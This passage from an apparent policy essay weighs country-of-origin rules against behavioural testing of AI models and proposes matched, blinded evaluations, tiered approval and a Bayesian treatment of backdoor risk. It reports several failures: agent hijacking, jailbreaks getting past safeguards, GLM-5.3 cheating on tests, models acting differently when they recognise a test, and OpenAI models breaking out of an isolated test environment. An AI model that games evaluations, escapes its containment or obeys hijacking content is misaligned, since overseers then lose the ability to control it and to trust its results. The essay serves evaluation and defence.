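Taiwan's relationship with China explains much of the difference. In April 2026 the National Security Bureau reported about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages made with generative AI as part of China's "cognitive warfare", according to Taipei Times (2026). It also counted more than 173 million attacks on the government's network in the first quarter, or nearly two million a day, though these must include many automated probes. Singapore has no comparable dispute with Beijing. A model that calls Taiwan a province of China would be embarrassing in a Singaporean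 office but a more serious problem in a Taiwanese ministry, because its output would amount to a denial that the ministry's own government exists.

These figures are a weaker argument against a local copy of Qwen, because the messages and attacks come from outside and an agency that gives up Qwen will receive just as many of them. The figures do justify assuming that China would use a backdoor or a stream of user data if it had one.

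Taiwan also has less to gain from Qwen than Singapore does. Its officials work in Mandarin, which all the leading American models handle well, while far fewer models are good at Burmese or Tamil. But Ko's test of Nvidia's model showed that American models are not necessarily safe for Taiwan. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) reports that Taiwan was already trying to speed up the development of its own models in 2024, partly to avoid imported bias. Singapore's domestic alternative, SEA-LION, is built partly from Qwen.

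The intended uses also differ, though they may overlap. Taiwan's rule applies to government offices that handle confidential material. AI Singapore publishes a model for others to adapt, and most of the risk falls on whoever adapts it. But Tan's speech also promoted a competition in which developers used models such as SEA-LION to build tools for health care, finance and the public sector, so some of those tools may end up in government offices.

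Neither government offers a neutral standard. Taiwan's inspectors belong to an intelligence agency whose job is to counter China, and they didn't test whether the models were useful. AI Singapore worked with Alibaba on the model and tested mainly for usefulness. It didn't test for bias on the South China Sea, where Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all have claims that conflict with China's. This omission matters because SEA-LION is meant to serve speakers of those countries' languages, and the bureau found that Alibaba's app tended to take Beijing's side on the dispute. Asking Qwen-SEA-LION the bureau's questions in Vietnamese, Filipino and Malay would show whether the regional training changed the answers.

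## How evaluations could separate origin from behaviour

Comparing Qwen with Qwen-SEA-LION would isolate the effect of AI Singapore's training, because the two models have nearly everything else in common. Nationality is harder to isolate because nobody can train the same model once in Beijing and once in San Francisco. A tester has to find Chinese and American models that are alike in other ways and see what difference remains. CAISI's published evaluations weren't designed to do this. In 2025, for example, CAISI compared open Chinese models mostly with closed American ones.

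### A matched and blinded comparison

The tester should match models by openness first, because closed models usually come with filters on the developer's servers and can't run on the tester's own machines. The tester should also match them by size. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models?* compares standard and "safeguard" versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Size affected resistance to attack more than the safeguard training did. If a tester compared gpt-oss with the far larger Kimi K3, part of any difference might come from size.

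The models should also have similar release dates, since developers train against published attacks and have more of them to use for a newer model. They should be similarly capable too. In the hijacking test that CAISI used on GLM-5.2, an agent can complete the attacker's task fully or only in part, so an agent too weak to finish the task may look safer than it is.

Good matches will be hard to find. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so no American open model could have matched it on both date and capability. The only American model CAISI could match with DeepSeek V4 on cost was closed. A tester may have to accept a somewhat weaker American model and use results from other models to estimate how much capability alone changes the score.

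Matching can also remove part of what the tester wants to measure. If Chinese developers built smaller models because they had fewer chips, matching on size would hide one effect of nationality. This would matter more to a historian than to a buyer, who can already see a model's size and release date and wants to know whether nationality adds any information.

The tester should then run every model on the same chips, with the same program, tools and computing budget, because small choices can change the scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an answer format that Zhipu recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also ran a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, because Zhipu seemed to use that version for its own customers. Both choices are reasonable, but the tester has to put the same effort into finding good settings for the American models.

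Evaluations also need to measure the effect of filters separately. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This result helps a company choose between the two products, but they differ in country, developer, openness and filtering, so it can't show which of these was responsible. A tester could measure the filter's contribution by running GLM-5.3 and an American open model with the same filter and again without it.

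Graders shouldn't know who made the model they are grading. In CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, other AI models decided whether each answer fully complied with a harmful request, and CAISI doesn't mention hiding the developer's name from them. A grader who sees "DeepSeek" above a borderline answer may judge it more harshly, and an AI grader may favour answers that resemble its own. The tester should remove names and phrases like "I am Qwen", shuffle the answers, use graders from more than one developer, and have people check a sample.

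Afterwards, the tester can ask the graders to guess each model's country. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed. It will often fail on political questions, where the answer reveals the model's origin. Blinding matters least for hijacking tests, because a program can check whether the agent sent the password.

Evaluators should also test the hosted service and the downloaded weights separately. CAISI warned that Zhipu's service might produce different results from CAISI's own copy of GLM-5.2, especially on security. If the service refuses a request that the downloaded copy answers, the likely cause is a filter or a different version of the model. The two tests need different questions of equal difficulty, because the developer can see everything sent to its servers and could train on it.

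### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 hijacking scenarios on one model from each of seven developers. The developers and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Developer (invented) | Country | Weights | Scenarios in which the model was hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | China | Open | 30% |
| B | China | Open | 42% |
| C | China | Open | 48% |
| D | US | Open | 28% |
| E | US | Open | 36% |
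| F | US | Closed, filters on | 4% |
| G | US | Closed, filters on | 8% |

The Chinese models average 40% and the closed American models 6%, a gap of 34 percentage points. A press release could truthfully say that the Chinese models were more than six times as easy to hijack. But the open American models average 32%, so the gap splits into two parts:

40 − 6 = (40 − 32) + (32 − 6) = 8 + 26.

Only 8 of the 34 points remain when the comparison is with American open models. The other 26 separate American models from each other, so nationality can't explain them. They could come from openness, filters or anything else that distinguishes F and G from D and E.

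The remaining eight points are a real difference between these five open models, since with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance would seldom move a model's rate by more than three points. A buyer choosing among the five should pick D on these results. A buyer who went by nationality might choose E over A and get the model that is easier to hijack.

The eight-point gap is much weaker evidence about Chinese developers in general, because the example includes only three of them and two American developers with open models. Of the ten ways to label two of the five open models American, two produce a gap at least this large in the same direction, so it would appear 20% of the time if the labels were assigned at random. Even if both American models had beaten all three Chinese ones, the figure would be 10%. Running more scenarios wouldn't help, and adding more models from the same developers would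 help only a little, because each developer builds its models with shared staff, data and habits. The tester needs more developers, but few companies in either country publish large models.

CAISI's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the test is supposed to represent. Some of the models CAISI compared had statistically significant differences in accuracy on a test's own questions, but these differences were no longer significant when CAISI accounted for the choice of questions.

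Even if the gap held across many developers, its cause would still be unknown and could be regulation, money or customer demand. If the gap disappeared entirely, that would be no evidence about backdoors, because a hijacking test isn't designed to detect them.

Real gaps may not shrink as much as this invented one. Ticong reports that in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests and the American models with 5 to 12%. The American models in that evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss. If its result was within the 5 to 12% range, openness explains little of the jailbreak gap. But all the Chinese models came from DeepSeek and the only open American one came from OpenAI, so this would compare two companies rather than two countries.

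### How suspicion and test results combine

For backdoors, an official's suspicion before the test matters as much as the result. Suppose that she thinks there is a 2% chance that a Chinese model contains a backdoor and a 0.2% chance that an American one does. These figures are also invented. Both models pass a test that catches a fraction s of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If p is her estimate before the test, the chance that a model has a backdoor despite passing is

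p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.02 and s = 0.5, this is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1%.

| | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 0.2% |
| After passing a test that catches 50% of backdoors | About 1% | About 0.1% |
| After passing a test that catches 99% of backdoors | About 0.02% | About 0.002% |

Passing either test reduces both models' risks in nearly the same proportion, so the Chinese model remains about ten times as risky as the other. If the official only wants to know which model is safer, a pass won't change her answer, however good the test is.

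But an agency usually has to decide whether a risk is small enough. If it accepts a risk of up to 0.5%, the Chinese model would still be above the limit after the weaker test, but far below it after the stronger one. A test that catches 90% of backdoors would reduce the Chinese model's risk to about 0.2%, the American model's risk before testing. So an agency that distrusts a developer could ask for more testing instead of excluding its models, if a strong enough test exists.

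If the weaker test wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, a flagged Chinese model would have about a 17% chance of containing a backdoor, and a flagged American model about a 2% chance. Most flagged models would be clean, and the flagged American model would be about as likely to contain a backdoor as the Chinese model was before testing.

Nobody knows how likely an untested model is to contain a backdoor, because there are no public cases to count. How often detectors catch backdoors in large models is also uncertain. An agency can't rely on simply combining detectors, either. Two tests that each catch half of all backdoors will together catch three quarters only if their misses are unrelated, and similar detectors probably miss some of the same backdoors.

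The calculation is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. If one official starts out ten times as suspicious of a model as another, their estimates of the risk will still differ about tenfold after the model passes a test. But passing a very good test can make both estimates too small to affect the decision. With a weak test, the decision depends mostly on their initial suspicions.

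### What testing can and can't settle

| Concern | What a test can do | What else the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data an app sends, known hijacking attacks, refusals on chosen topics, skill at the agency's tasks | Largely settle it for the version tested | A new test when the version changes |
| Backdoors, new attacks, slant on untested topics, ancestry | Put a rough limit on the risk | Limited permissions, human review, provenance records |
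| Legal compulsion, future updates, licence changes, dependence on a supplier | Very little | Contracts, self-hosting, a replacement model or a rule about origin |

Many everyday worries about a model are easy to test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. An agency could give Kimi K3 a hundred ambiguous instructions from its own work and count how often the model acts without asking. The result would apply only to that copy and that kind of work, but the agency doesn't need it to apply more widely.

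A good test result for backdoors, new attacks, political slant or ancestry lowers the risk by an amount that is hard to state. Legal compulsion is different because it concerns what a government might order later. A hosted service can pass every test in March and receive an order to hand over data in April, so a rule about jurisdiction suits this concern much better than a test does. Future updates raise a similar problem for hosted models. A downloaded copy stays the same, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes, but an agency will eventually want a newer version.

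Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Testing the model cannot show whether that licence permits what an agency's contractors plan to do, which is a question for lawyers. Nor can it show whether the next model will come on the same terms.

Concern about dependence can be a reason to prefer a Chinese model. After the June withdrawal of Anthropic's best models, a government outside the United States could reasonably consider a downloaded copy of Qwen more dependable. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

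### Existing guidance and tiered approval

Official guidance so far mostly covers how to test models, not which ones to approve. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft from January 2026. An agency that followed it would decide what it wanted to learn, choose suitable benchmarks, run them, then analyse and report the results. Deciding the purpose first would prevent the common mistake of citing a jailbreak score in a decision about data protection. CAISI concedes that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation. Under its work on statistics, an agency would also have to report how uncertain a score is and whether it covers only the questions asked.

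NIST's list of publications, where the centre now appears as CAISSI, includes a draft guide to measuring "uplift" that is open for comment until February 2027. Uplift usually means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. An agency would have to run trials with its own staff to measure it.

In March 2026, CAISI (2026) signed an agreement with GSA to support USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies try out and use AI systems. The two bodies plan to write guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and build tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA says it wants clearer and more consistent tests before agencies use systems in real settings. Agencies would have to test models on their own work and keep measuring after approval. The agreement covers performance, security and functionality, so GSA's contract clause still governs nationality.

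NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published its own guide to evaluation practice in July. The guide doesn't cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), the interpretation of results, or problems specific to testing agents. An agency relying on it alone would have no method for testing whether an email assistant can be hijacked. For agents, the guide refers readers to CAISI's draft and other work.

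UK AISI's method is close to the matching described above, though it proposes no approval rule for agencies. It looks for closed models with about the same cyber ability as an open one and compares their release dates. On this measure, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. An agency therefore has perhaps half a year to strengthen its defences before attackers can download open models with the hacking skills that closed models have now.

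*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system for developers deciding how openly to release a model. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the evidence of safety its developer would need before publishing the weights. Public institutions would have a separate role, which includes regulating how people use models and putting safeguards in place.

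An agency could adapt the idea by basing the tiers on the job it wants a model to do. Tests for accuracy and omissions might be enough for a model that summarises public documents on an isolated machine, if a person reads every summary. A model that reads outside email and can act on it would also have to resist hijacking, including attacks written specially for it, and would get only the permissions it needs. If a model writes code for critical systems, the agency could require a backdoor scan, records of the model's ancestry and a separate security review of the code. In this tier, the agency would have reason to demand stronger evidence if the developer is exposed to a hostile government. Some agencies might decide that no existing test is strong enough for a model they distrust, and exclude it from that job only.

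Approval would have to apply to a particular model file. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often did not detect the change. An agency that retrains an approved model should therefore test it again.

The same tiers would apply to American models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in an environment it believed was isolated when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model's behaviour as the most important news of a week that Washington and Beijing spent arguing about whose models people should use. A rule against Chinese AI would not have screened out the OpenAI models, but limits on what a model can reach might have contained them.

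### Cost, gaming and speed

The computing needed to test a model can be inexpensive. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated company network cost roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten attempts with each model would cost about $1,320. Building the tests and hiring people who understand the results cost far more, as does renting enough chips to run Kimi K3.

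Agencies can share much of this expense. More than 25 federal agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). UK AISI has also released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. A small town still couldn't run a matched comparison, so it would have to rely on somebody else's results and use a digital fingerprint to check that its model file was the same as the one tested.

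Gaming is a harder problem, because developers can train on public tests and models can behave better when they recognise a test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has started a programme that grades models on data reserved for testing. The programme will begin with models that process images as well as language, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so for now it will be of limited use to an agency buying a text model.

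Secret questions prevent memorisation, but a model may still recognise a test by its style. Testers can make this less likely by copying real office tasks, and agencies can check whether the model behaves the same way after deployment. Testers also need to look at how a model reached its answers, since GLM-5.3 reached some of its answers by cheating, as Pogorelec describes. Suppliers can still game evaluations despite these measures, but they can also game origin rules by renaming a Chinese model or getting a foreign investor to reduce its stake to just under 20%.

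The last objection is that new models arrive faster than testers can assess them. CAISI dated its report on GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in only a week, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August, and CAISI's assessment appeared on 17 September, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu had said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Such a delay would help agencies more if the developer gave testers the weights during it.

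Few agencies need a model in its first month, so an agency could treat every new model, from any country, as unapproved until somebody has tested it. Like an origin rule, this would give the agency an answer on release day. Delay is also a smaller problem for downloaded weights, because old results remain valid for the attacks tested. An agency that uses a hosted service would need a short set of tests it could run daily and a contract requiring notice of changes.
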